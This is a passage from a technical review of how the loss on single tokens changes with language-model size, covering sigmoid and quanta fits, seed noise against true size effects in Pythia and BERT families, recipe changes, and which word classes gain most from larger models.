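If the pulse is narrow compared with the range over which p(τ) changes, g blurs the spectrum only slightly, and the mean falls at a rate proportional to p(x). A spectrum that declines as τ to the power −1.1 then produces a mean that approaches its floor as x to the power −0.1. The arithmetic is the same as in the table above and in the quanta model, but it uses measured learning times instead of assumed skill frequencies.

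For the model-size experiment, Wang and colleagues measured size by the number of arithmetic operations a model performs per token, excluding the token tables. A plain parameter count would overstate the effective size of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. The 60 variants run from 0.42 to 5.00 billion operations per token, a 12-fold range. Along the frontier of best-tuned models, the mean loss followed a power law, the learning-time spectrum had a long tail, and the convolution closely matched the measured rate of improvement.

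Their clearest evidence that timing controls the shape of the mean comes from an experiment on training steps. They trained a small network on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths and scored only the answer. When all ten lengths were equally common, the network still learned the short expressions first and the long ones last, and the loss on single answers still dropped fairly sharply, from guesswork to near certainty. But the mean loss fell almost in a straight line, with no clear power law. The shape of the mean therefore depends on the mixture of difficulties.

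The reconstruction is less informative about single tokens. A sigmoid has one transition between two levels, so the method finds one main transition per token even if the token's loss had three. A sigmoid also moves in only one direction. Wang and colleagues let Δ be negative in the training-step experiment because token losses can rise as well as fall, and they mention forgetting as one cause. A rising sigmoid can represent a token that gets steadily worse, but not one that improves and then deteriorates, and the fit will treat such a reversal as noise. The model-size results do not count rising tokens separately, so they do not show how many tokens have losses that rise with model size.

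Matching the mean closely is also easier than matching each token closely, because a sigmoid that is too high at one size tends to be too low at another, and these errors largely cancel across many tokens. Wang and colleagues present the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the dominant event from noisy data and do not claim that learning follows it exactly.

The events they extract are often modest. Across types of text, the median Δ is about 0.8 nats, which multiplies the token's probability by about 2.3, for example from 10% to 23%. Their plots of raw token curves look more dramatic, but they chose those examples for their strong signal. The median "learned" token has become noticeably more probable, whereas the quanta model treats skills as all-or-nothing.

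### One step or several?

Michaud and colleagues saw several improvements in most tokens, while Wang and colleagues fitted only one improvement per token. Much of this difference could come from the method. For example, a hypothetical token whose loss at six evenly spaced model sizes is 6, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2 nats improves twice. Yet the best single sigmoid accounts for 93% of the variation, with one gentle slope across nearly the whole range. A straight line accounts for 91% with half as many parameters. With noise added, nobody could tell one step, two steps and steady improvement apart from the quality of the fit.

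Having few sizes makes this worse. The 60 runs include those used to search for good settings, so the frontier that each token's sigmoid has to fit may contain far fewer than 60 points. Many tokens will also have their main drop outside the tested range of sizes. At the rate used in the table, only about 22% of the waiting tokens would drop within a 12-fold increase in size. For the others, the sigmoid has little to fit except small fluctuations, so the estimated learning size means very little.

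The studies' different ranges of model size could produce a real difference in the number of steps, apart from any effect of fitting. Pythia's 340-fold range contains more than eight doublings, while Wang and colleagues' 12-fold range contains between three and four. If, for illustration, each token improved at random, once every three doublings on average, about 23% of tokens would improve at most once across the Pythia models, compared with 67% across the narrower range. Both groups could therefore report different numbers of steps for the same tokens and both be correct.

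Tuning each size separately is a less convincing explanation. It should remove some false steps from the curves, since a Pythia model with slightly unsuitable settings can make a token appear to stall at one size and recover at the next. But Wang and colleagues tuned for the mean loss, and two designs with the same mean loss can differ on individual tokens, so tuning may smooth the mean while adding scatter to the curves of individual tokens. It also doesn't particularly explain why a token that improves three times would improve only once.

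The amount of training text probably had more effect. The other study trained each model on 10 billion tokens, which is about 25 tokens per parameter for its smallest models and fewer than two for its largest. Pythia 6.9B received more than 40. A skill that requires both a large model and a lot of text could therefore appear in the biggest Pythia models but not in the other study's biggest models, and the curves for single tokens in that study would then have fewer steps.

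Researchers make different assumptions about how skills combine. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues assume that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned every skill it depends on, so the loss drops once even for a token that needs ten skills. Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill helps a little, so the loss falls in a series of smaller drops.

A controlled experiment by Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, shows why partial knowledge often helps. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined a private yes-or-no calculation with one shared with other tasks. The answer was "no" only when both calculations gave "yes". If the network has learned neither calculation, its best prediction is "yes" with 75% probability, for an average loss of 0.56 nats. Once it learns the private calculation, it can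 answer with certainty whenever that calculation gives "no", which is half the time. In the other half, both answers are still equally likely, so its average loss is 0.35 nats. Learning the shared calculation as well brings the loss to zero. In the example they highlight, the loss levelled off near 0.35 before falling sharply.

Minniti and colleagues also trained a network on 64 tasks that each required only one skill. Each task's loss fell sharply, but the weighted mean took 22.6 times as long to fall as the median task did. The same theory can therefore explain why loss drops once for tokens that need a single skill and in several steps for tokens that need more. Natural text is full of partial clues. For example, grammar may narrow the next word to a noun, the topic may narrow it to a few dozen nouns, and a fact may narrow it to one. A decline in several steps therefore seems more likely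 to be typical of language, although these experiments followed small networks through training and did not vary their size.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) similarly argues that in real training runs, a single example can benefit from several distinct breakthroughs, while its loss curve shows only their combined effect. Its method splits the change in an example's loss by the direction in which the model's parameters moved, which can reveal breakthroughs hidden in the total. By the same reasoning, a token whose log-probability seems to change gradually with model size may depend on several abrupt changes that overlap.

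A token's log-probability may equally depend on no discrete quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process could be the simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports one part of the quanta theory by deriving power-law frequencies for subtasks from a mathematical model of the data, but it suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. Tokens would then improve fastest at different points, but without any real steps.

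Wang and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that single tokens follow power laws, but it has some support. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* found no single formula that described all its token curves, but a power law approximated a substantial fraction of them well. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) offers a reason. When the right answer has a probability close to one, the softmax and the usual training loss together make the remaining error shrink as a power of training time, with an exponent of one third, almost regardless of what the model is learning. If individual contexts can behave this way, the mean can follow a power law without a long-tailed spectrum of steps. Both results concern the amount of training, and neither has a direct counterpart for model size.

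At least some sharp changes during training are not accidents of a single run. Wang and colleagues saw the loss on the same tokens drop at similar points in three runs, and Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), also found that single-token curves are reproducible. Wang and colleagues have released the loss histories of a million tokens from their training-step experiment. Researchers could use these to test whether one step, two steps or a smooth curve best predicts checkpoints left out of the fit. The same comparison across model sizes would require a family with many more sizes than Pythia's eight, all trained with the same recipe and with several runs at each size.

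## How much of the movement between two sizes is chance, or a change in the recipe?

Most points on a size curve come from a single training run, so one reversal on one token is weak evidence about the effect of size. On single tokens, seed noise (the variation between runs of the same recipe) is often larger than the gain from moving up one size.

### A reversal on one token

Suppose that a token's true log-probability rises by 0.1 nats at every step to a larger model. That is slightly more than the average gain between neighboring Pythia models above 410M. Suppose also that each training run adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. The difference between two runs contains both errors, so its standard deviation is 0.2 × √2, or 0.283 nats. The step reverses whenever this noise outweighs the gain:

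P(reversal) = Φ(−0.1 / 0.283) ≈ 0.36,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. About 36% of steps reverse even though the underlying trend is perfectly monotonic. A family of eight sizes has seven steps, so a typical token would show two or three reversals. Getting the rate down to 5% would take 22 runs at every size.

Averaging over tokens takes much less compute than averaging over runs, provided the noise on different tokens is independent. The table keeps the same gain and the same noise per run.

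| What is compared between two sizes | Standard deviation of the difference (nats) | Steps that reverse |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one run per size | 0.283 | 36% |
| One token, three runs per size | 0.163 | 27% |
| One token, ten runs per size | 0.089 | 13% |
| Mean of 100 tokens, independent noise | 0.028 | 0.02% |
| Mean of 100 tokens, noise correlated at 0.1 | 0.093 | 14% |

The last row shows how much depends on independence. If the noise on any two tokens within a run has correlation ρ, the noise in the mean of n tokens has variance

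σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n].

The second part shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first does not. At a correlation of 0.1, averaging over a million tokens reduces chance variation no more than averaging over ten independent ones. Tokens would be correlated like this if the model happened to learn some widely used skill badly, or if its training became unstable.

Noise can also be correlated between sizes, which has the opposite effect, because any noise that two neighboring models share cancels when one model's log-probability is subtracted from the other's. If half of the noise variance were shared, the reversal rate for a single token would fall from 36% to 31%. Some sharing is plausible in Pythia, since every model was trained on the same text in the same order.

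### Fifty BERT classifiers of each size

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, by Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), is the most careful attempt to separate chance from real decline. They worked with BERT, an older type of model that learns by filling in masked words. They pretrained five sizes, from MINI (4 layers, 256 units wide) to LARGE (24 layers, 1,024 wide), with ten random seeds each. They then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on each of three classification tasks, which gave 50 classifiers per size and task. Most of their published results are for MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

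In a comparison of one LARGE model with one BASE model, the next size down, the instances on which LARGE does worse could all be due to chance. LARGE was worse on 4.5% of instances and better on 7%. But two BASE models with different fine-tuning seeds also disagreed on about 8% of instances, though their overall accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points. When the pretraining seeds differed as well, the disagreement rose to between 10% and 11%. About half of that, or 5% of instances, would look like decline in a comparison of two models of the same size, which is slightly more than the 4.5% found between LARGE and BASE.

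Zhong and colleagues corrected for this in four steps:

1. They combined the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model into one predictor, leaving ten independent predictors per size. For each instance, they recorded the share of the ten that answered correctly.
2. They subtracted the smaller size's share from the larger size's, and counted the instances where the difference fell below some negative threshold.
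3. They mixed the sizes, comparing five small and five large predictors with the other five small and five large. The two groups have the same makeup, so any difference between them is chance. They counted how often it fell below the same threshold.
4. They subtracted the second count from the first, and took the largest result over all thresholds.

The result is a lower bound on how often the larger size is truly worse. If the larger size is truly no worse on an instance, the mixed comparison produces a big apparent decline at least as often as the real comparison does. The subtraction therefore removes at least the expected number of false alarms, along with real declines too small to stand out.

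Between MINI and LARGE, 4.22% of instances fell below the best threshold and chance accounted for 0.35%, so LARGE was worse on at least 3.9% of instances, even though its overall accuracy was about 10 points higher. Between BASE and LARGE, the bound was 1.2%, roughly a quarter of the naive figure. The bounds grow with the number of pretraining seeds, and with only two per size they are 1.9% and 0.4%. A standard significance test, corrected for the number of instances, detected no decline between BASE and LARGE even with ten seeds.

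Wrong or debatable labels account for some of the declines. Zhong and colleagues read the instances that MINI almost always got right and LARGE almost always got wrong, and found more such labels than usual, though some labels were correct. They also found that instances that improved from MINI to MEDIUM tended to improve again from MEDIUM to LARGE, so the first change helps predict the second.

Their figures also let us check how independent the noise is across instances. MNLI's test set for this comparison has about 10,000 instances. If two runs disagree on 10.7% of them and the noise on each instance is independent, the standard deviation of overall accuracy between runs should be 0.23 percentage points. The measured values were 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the noise in these models averages out almost as well as independent noise would.

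However, these models are fine-tuned classifiers, not next-token predictors, and the analysis records only whether each answer was right. An answer can stay the same despite a large change in log-probability, or change because of a very small one. The 4% is good evidence that real declines on single instances exist, but it doesn't estimate how many token instances lose log-probability in a family such as Pythia. The method would be easy to apply to next-token predictors, using mean log-probabilities instead of the share of correct answers.

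### How far repeated Pythia runs agree

For next-token predictors, the main resource is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It adds nine training runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters), for 50 runs in all. Each seed changes the starting weights and the order of the text. It also changes which documents are next to each other in a training sequence, because the software shuffles documents before packing them. The recipe, including the batch size, stays the same.

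Average performance was stable across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs pick the same answer 62.5% of the time, so training the model again would change more than a third of its answers.

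Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, were outliers. They were the only runs with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, and the only ones whose loss spiked during training. Such a spike can shift the log-probabilities of many tokens at once, and averaging over tokens would not remove that shift. Two bad runs in ten are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but if EleutherAI had released one of them as its only 410M model, every size curve would have an odd point at 410M.

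Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size to compare predictions token by token, on 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' full distributions over the next token:

KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

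Runs moved sharply apart between steps 256 and 2,000, even though the loss of each kept falling. Runs of the larger models then slowly came back together, while runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The measured disagreement at 410M may be too high, because the five seeds Fehlauer and colleagues chose include seed 3, one of the two outliers.

Runs differ far more on some tokens than on others. By the end of training, they agreed closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but not on nouns and other content words. On rare tokens, the models differed more after training than before it. Runs also agreed well on tokens that the models predicted with near certainty, but above a loss of about 1 bit (0.7 nats), agreement depended little on how hard the token was. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*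 likewise reports more variation between runs on tokens with a high loss. The tokens that contribute most to the mean loss are therefore also among those that vary most between runs.

In the examples that Fehlauer and colleagues list, the divergence ranges from 0.01 to 2.9 and is about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the ranking. When two distributions are close, KL divergence is roughly half the average squared difference between their log-probabilities. A divergence of 0.41 then corresponds to a typical difference of somewhat under 1 nat between two runs of the same size, compared with the 0.28 assumed in the invented example above.

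### What a wider network changes

In theory, larger models should agree more because a network's random starting weights have less influence on its output when there are more units in each layer to average over. The number of units in each layer is the network's width. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and transformers (the architecture behind current language models) at many widths and tracked their outputs on individual test items. They used µP, which adjusts the starting weights and learning rates with width so that a network's internal features change by a similar amount during training at any width.

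As the networks got wider, the logit of the correct answer on a fixed token from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, approached a common curve. Across the test set, logits came steadily closer to those of the widest network, and the gap between each width and the next shrank. This is about the most direct evidence available that a single token's logit can approach a limit in an orderly way. The loss curves for this text matched for a full pass through the data only at widths of around 4,000 or more. Narrower networks matched at first and fell behind later.

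A narrow network differs from the limit for two reasons. The first is variance, which comes from the random start and shrinks in inverse proportion to width. Averaging the logits of many networks trained from different starts removes it. The second is the gap that remains after averaging, which Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width. In their language and image experiments, a large ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, and at small widths the bias was much larger than the variance.

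Variance produces random reversals in size curves, which more runs or more tokens can average away. Bias is a real effect of size, so averaging does not remove it. It makes the average loss fall regularly with width, and a power law with a floor fitted the Wikitext losses with an R² above 0.99. However, the theory does not require the bias on a single token to shrink monotonically.

Vyas and colleagues held training time fixed and changed width but not depth. The differences between widths grew as training went on. When networks saw the same data many times, some of the regularities no longer held, and with half of the labels deliberately scrambled, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Pythia's developers did not use µP, so the inverse law is only a rough guide for Pythia.

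The extra Pythia runs agree with each other, at least in how they distribute attention. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measured how much attention each token of a text receives, and correlated each run's results with the average of the other nine runs of the same size. The correlation was 0.78 at 14M, 0.95 at 160M and 0.94 at 410M. Agreement in attention, which is internal to the model, doesn't guarantee agreement in log-probabilities.

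### Seeds against sizes

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured differences between seeds and between sizes on the same scale. They computed the log-probability that each Pythia model gives to each of 10,000 texts from the Pile, averaging 972 bytes, and subtracted each model's average to leave only the differences between texts. Half the mean squared difference between two models' adjusted values estimates the KL divergence between them. After excluding the two outlier runs, they found a divergence of 0.11 bits per byte between fully trained 410M models with different seeds.

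Because the divergence is based on squared differences, the divergence between two sizes is the sum of a true size effect and the noise from each model, if the noise is independent. A 410M model contributes half of 0.11, or 0.055. Nobody has measured the noise at the larger sizes this way, so the table below estimates the share due to chance twice, once assuming that the noise stays as large as at 410M and once assuming that it falls in inverse proportion to width.

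| Pythia models compared | Divergence (bits per byte) | Chance, if noise is constant | Chance, if noise falls with width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M and 1B | 0.28 | 39% | 29% |
| 1B and 1.4B | 0.15 | 73% | 37% |
| 1.4B and 2.8B | 0.21 | 52% | 24% |
| 2.8B and 6.9B | 0.21 | 52% | 17% |
| 410M and 6.9B | 1.7 | 6% | 4% |

Chance probably accounts for roughly a sixth to a third of the squared movement between neighboring sizes, and possibly more, but only about a twentieth over the whole range. That is a good reason to trust the overall direction of a size curve more than any one of its steps. Kishino and colleagues subtracted the average improvement, and including it would make the share due to chance even smaller.

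These figures describe whole texts, and the share due to noise could well be higher for single tokens, because a better model tends to improve on many tokens of the same text, and such gains add up faster than independent noise. As a rough conversion, a divergence of 0.11 bits per byte means that two 410M runs typically differ by about 12 nats on a text. If a text has about 250 tokens and their noise is independent, the runs typically differ by 0.77 nats on each token, close to the estimate from the token-by-token comparison above.

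With noise of that size, a token whose true gain is 0.1 nats would reverse at 45% of steps. Larger models should be less noisy, but their gains are smaller too. Pythia 12B is five times as wide as the 410M model, so under the inverse law its noise would be a bit less than half as large. The mean gain from 6.9B to 12B is only 0.044 nats, and the estimated reversal rate for a token with that gain is again about 45%. A token that gains 2 nats over the same step would almost never reverse. Even with one run per size, a large change on a single token can therefore be informative, but a small one rarely is.

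### When the recipe changes with size

Repeating a run with different seeds cannot reveal a problem in the recipe, because every run of a given size uses the same recipe. If the learning rate suits one size badly, averaging ten runs will reduce the noise between seeds, but all ten models will still be slightly worse. This may explain the off-trend Pythia 6.9B model described earlier.

The averaging argument helps to separate chance from a change in recipe. In the deduplicated Pythia models, the mean loss rises by 0.031 nats from 1B to 1.4B. If single tokens differ between runs by 0.8 nats and the noise is independent, a mean over a million tokens should vary by less than 0.001, so ordinary token noise cannot produce that reversal. Either bad luck affecting a whole run or a difference in recipe must have shifted many tokens at once. The 1B model's unusual depth and number format, described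 earlier, are possible causes.

**Learning rate** is the setting that changes most often between sizes. Developers usually lower it for larger models, as Pythia's did, because a rate that works for a small model can make training a large one unstable. The rate affects how far a model gets in a fixed number of steps, and perhaps also how much its runs disagree. It cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Pythia's three smallest sizes share a learning rate and, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, still differ in how well their runs agree. Under µP the best rate stays nearly constant across widths, so a family trained that way would remove much of the doubt about whether differences between sizes come from the learning rate.

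Changes in batch size could explain kinks in OPT's size curves, but not in those of the final Pythia models. A larger batch makes each update less noisy but means fewer updates for the same amount of text. When batch size changes between two model sizes, the difference in their results combines the effect of more parameters with the effect of different training.

The ratio of depth to width is harder to hold fixed, because both have to grow for a model to get much bigger. In one step of the BERT ladder, from MINI to SMALL, the width doubles while the number of layers stays at four. Zhong and colleagues estimate that at least 9% of MNLI instances improve in this step and at least 3% get worse, using a version of their bound that treats all 50 runs as independent. Real declines therefore appear even when only the width changes in the architecture.

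Distillation is a larger change in the recipe. A small model learns to match the probabilities of a larger teacher model instead of learning only from the token that came next. Google trained the 2B and 9B models of its Gemma 2 family this way and the 27B model on ordinary next-token prediction. A distilled model receives a target for every token in the vocabulary, so the log-probabilities it gives to wrong answers should lie closer to its teacher's than those of an ordinary model of the same size. A curve through all three Gemma 2 models would therefore mix two training methods, and a bend at 27B could come from the change in method alone. Measuring that effect would require training a model of one size both ways.

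### Ladders with repeated runs

Few model families make it possible to check both problems at once. Van der Wal and colleagues counted the runs available before they released PolyPythias: 25 of BERT at one size, ten of GPT-2 spread over two sizes up to 355M, and ten of Llama 2 at 7B, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. PolyPythias covers more sizes, but none above 410M.

The best recent exception is Delphi, a series of open models that van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used to forecast benchmark scores in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. It covers twelve compute budgets, with models from 447M to 25B parameters, and has three seeds at every budget except the largest, which has one. Three runs per point would lower the reversal rate in the invented example only from 36% to 27%, but they are more useful for measuring the noise. Eleven budgets with three runs each leave 22 degrees of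 freedom for estimating how much a single token's log-probability varies between seeds, assuming the variation is similar at every size. *Hinted Scaling Laws* averages accuracy over the seeds and does not look at single tokens, so the seeds have yet to be compared token by token.

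## Which kinds of words gain most from a larger model?

Larger models improve most on uncommon content words, such as names, nouns and adjectives, and much less on function words such as *must*. Most of the evidence comes from averages over classes of words, which cancel much of the seed noise that obscures single tokens. Many of the researchers study human reading and call the token loss surprisal, usually giving it in bits.

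### Common and rare words

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) found that the gap in surprisal between small and large models was widest for the rarest words and generally narrowed as words became more common. They compared 25 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo (an earlier EleutherAI family), OPT and Pythia families on about 121,000 words of stories, newspaper editorials, a detective novel and short passages. They sorted the words into five equal bands by their frequency in the Pile.

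Rare words have more room to improve because their loss starts higher. If a larger model cut the loss on every word by 20%, the loss would fall by 1.6 nats for a word at 8 nats and by 0.2 nats for a word at 1 nat. Rare words also tend to consist of several tokens, and Oh and colleagues add up the surprisal of a word's tokens, so a word of three tokens that each improve by 0.3 nats improves by 0.9. The advantage of rare words could be much smaller when measured per token or as a share of the starting loss.

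The gap also depends on how long the models have trained. Up to about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, surprisal in Pythia showed no strong trend with size. Models of all sizes learned common words first. From step 2,000, the larger models had lower surprisal because they kept improving on rare words while the smaller ones slowed down.

Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, reports an apparently opposite result. As models grew from 1B to 7B parameters, the loss on the 2,500 most common English words fell by 0.46 nats in Pythia and 0.40 in OLMo-2. The loss on rare words fell by only 0.06 nats in Pythia and 0.08 in OLMo-2.

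Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from their different definitions of "rare". Kim's rare words are the last 10,000 entries in a list of 333,333, and they make up about one word in 10,000 of the text used to compile that list. Oh and colleagues' rarest band is a fifth of their data. The 2,500 most common words cover about three quarters of ordinary text, so that band probably begins only a little further down the list and contains many everyday words. Kim also seems to give each of the 2,500 common words equal weight, since the published averages do not add up otherwise. The result for common words would then mostly reflect ordinary nouns and verbs, not the few dozen function words that make up much of any text. Both studies are compatible with gains that are small for function words, large for ordinary and moderately uncommon words, and small again for the very rarest. Nobody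 has plotted the gain against frequency finely enough to confirm this pattern.

### Names, nouns and adjectives

The earlier paper *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) quantifies the differences between word classes across 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families. Oh and Schuler used each word's surprisal and a few basic properties, such as its length, to predict how long people spend reading it. They then looked for the classes of words where the predictions got worse fastest as the models improved.

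Names, other nouns and adjectives gained more from a larger model than words did on average. Their average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits (1.4 nats) lower in the largest model than in the smallest, so the largest model gave them roughly four times the probability. For modal verbs, such as *can* and *must*, the difference was less than 1 bit.

Larger models may predict names better because they can store more word pairings. For example, a model that has stored the full name *Elvis Presley* can easily predict *Presley* after *Elvis*. People still slow down at names, so the reading times predicted from the larger model's probabilities are too short.

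The method selects classes by their effect on reading-time errors, so it could miss a class that gains a lot without affecting the fit. The averages are also over reading observations rather than tokens, so words that more people looked at get more weight. The 2-bit figure is therefore a rough guide to the size of the effect.

### Frequency, word sequences and similarity

Word frequency also helps predict the probability that a model gives a word, and its influence changes with model size. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters, on more than 110,000 words in sentences from the web. Each word was a single token for every model, so its log-probability did not have to be summed over several tokens. None of the sentences appeared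 in the training data.

They predicted each word's log-probability from three quantities:

- **Frequency:** the logarithm of how often the word occurs in a large body of text, whatever the context.
- **5-gram probability:** the logarithm of how often the word follows the four words before it. If the full sequence never occurs, the estimate falls back on a shorter one.
- **Similarity:** how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, according to a separate set of word vectors.

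The prediction is a weighted sum of the three plus a constant. Michaelov and colleagues fitted the weights separately at each checkpoint and found the same three phases in every model:

1. The weight on frequency rises sharply from about zero, and the weight on similarity rises with it. The 5-gram weight stays flat or dips slightly.
2. The weight on frequency falls, and the 5-gram weight rises steeply.
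3. All the weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

Early in training, when the frequency weight peaked, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probability, depending on the model. The share then fell, most in the largest Pythia models, but never dropped below half again. The 98% therefore describes a model that has learned little beyond word frequency, and the log-probabilities of a fully trained 12B model depend much more on something the three quantities leave out.

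Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier and ended with less weight on frequency and more on 5-grams than smaller models. The weight on similarity varied somewhat between models but followed the same general path, and the effect of size on it was not as clear.

An invented example shows how this shift affects single words. Suppose a small model has a weight of 0.3 on frequency and 0.4 on 5-grams, and a large model has 0.2 and 0.5, with everything else equal. After *the songs of Elvis*, the word *Presley* has a log frequency of −14 and a 5-gram log-probability of −1, so its weighted sum rises from −4.6 in the small model to −3.3 in the large one. The word *was* has a log frequency of −5 and a 5-gram log-probability of −7, so its sum falls from −4.3 to −4.5. The shift raises the sum for a rare word that fits its context and lowers it for a common word that does not, as one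 would expect from the frequency bands.

It may also explain the reading-time results. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) found that surprisal tracks reading times most closely in models whose predictions most resemble simple statistics of two- and three-word sequences. Larger models' predictions move further from those statistics as training continues.

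### Comparison with human guesses

A text provides only one next token per context. People asked to guess the next word give several answers, with different frequencies, so their guesses also test the probabilities a model assigns to plausible alternatives. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished English sentences, each with at least 100 guesses at the next word. They compared these guesses with the predictions of seven Pythia models, from 14M to 2.8B parameters. When a guessed word had several tokens, they used the probability of the first.

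The Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the words and the human ranking generally rose with model size. It was highest, at about 0.48, for the 2.8B model trained on deduplicated text. For *He hated bees and feared encountering a*, the top five continuations from Pythia 160M include the common word *new*. At 2.8B, *new* is no longer in the top five, and *colony* and a token that could begin *wasp* have entered it.

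Even when a model ranks words in a better order, its probabilities can still be wrong. The best model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people chose. Pythia was trained to predict written text, not to imitate people completing a sentence, so even perfect predictions of text need not match people's guesses. The improvement in meaning was also slight. Jacobs and Grobol compared which words counted as close neighbours in the human and model responses, and the overlap rose from 48.7% for the 70M model to 49.8% for the 2.8B model.

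Jacobs and Grobol found that the correlation between Pythia's predictions and 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 at 70M to 0.44 at 2.8B, whereas Michaelov and colleagues found that the 5-gram weight rises with size. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a plain correlation includes whatever 5-grams share with word frequency, while Michaelov and colleagues' regression separates the two. Jacobs and Grobol also took their counts from Wikipedia, which is much smaller than the Pile, so their scores probably fell back on shorter sequences more often. In both studies, larger models depend less on the simplest statistics.

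### Position in the text

A token's position matters because later tokens have more text before them. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues averaged the loss separately at different positions in passages of 1,024 tokens. The loss fell steadily with model size at every position except the first, where a model has no context and can do little more than learn which tokens often come first. Within a fixed model, the loss fell roughly as a power law in position, and it fell faster over the early tokens in larger models.

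The length of the training passages also affected how well models predicted those early tokens. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on eight-token passages, and even modestly sized ones could predict early tokens better than the largest models trained on 1,024-token passages. They suggest that a short-context model can use all its capacity for the early positions.

Later work gives a more exact picture of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes it for language as a power law plus a constant, and notes that images do not follow it. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, found a better fit with a hyperbola:

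loss at position i = a₀ / (1 + a₁ i) + a₂.

Here a₂ is the level the loss approaches late in the passage, a₀ sets how much higher the loss is at the start, and a₁ sets how quickly it falls. In models with 9.8M and 58M parameters, this curve explained more than 95% of the variation in loss with position at over 99% of checkpoints. After early training, a₀ and a₁ barely changed, so further training lowered the loss by about the same amount at every position.

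*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports a similar result for model size. It subtracted the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. After an abrupt change early in training, this difference was about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models must therefore gain about as much at position 50 as at position 500, so if the gain varies with position, most of that variation is in the first few dozen tokens.

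This is somewhat surprising, because one would expect larger models' lead to widen with position if they used distant text better. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law in the amount of preceding text, and studies how loss improves as a model learns to use longer contexts.

Larger models seem to make more use of distant text when predicting rare words. Oh and colleagues cut the context of words in the rarest band to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal rose in every Pythia model, and more in the larger ones. The larger models still predicted these words better with only nine tokens, so their use of distant text accounts for only part of their advantage. An effect confined to rare words could easily disappear in an average over all tokens.

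### Every size step, or only the ends

These trends differ in how closely researchers have checked them between the smallest and largest models.

| Change with model size | Models compared | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal predicts reading times less well | 17 models from GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT | Every size step |
| Loss falls at positions after the first | Kaplan and colleagues' 1,024-token models | Steadily across sizes |
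| Predictions rank words more as people do | Pythia, 14M to 2.8B | Generally, not shown for every step |
| Word frequency has less weight | Pythia, 14M to 12B | Generally, not shown for every step |
| Rare words gain more than common ones | 25 models from four families | Across the range, not shown for every step |
| Names, nouns and adjectives gain more than modals | 17 models from GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT | Between smallest and largest |

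The reading-time trend is the most consistent. It held at all 14 steps in the three families and on both sets of reading times that Oh and Schuler used, including at OPT's 350M model, which has a different architecture. But the trend is in how well surprisal predicts reading times over a whole text, so it does not establish that any particular class of words improved at every step.

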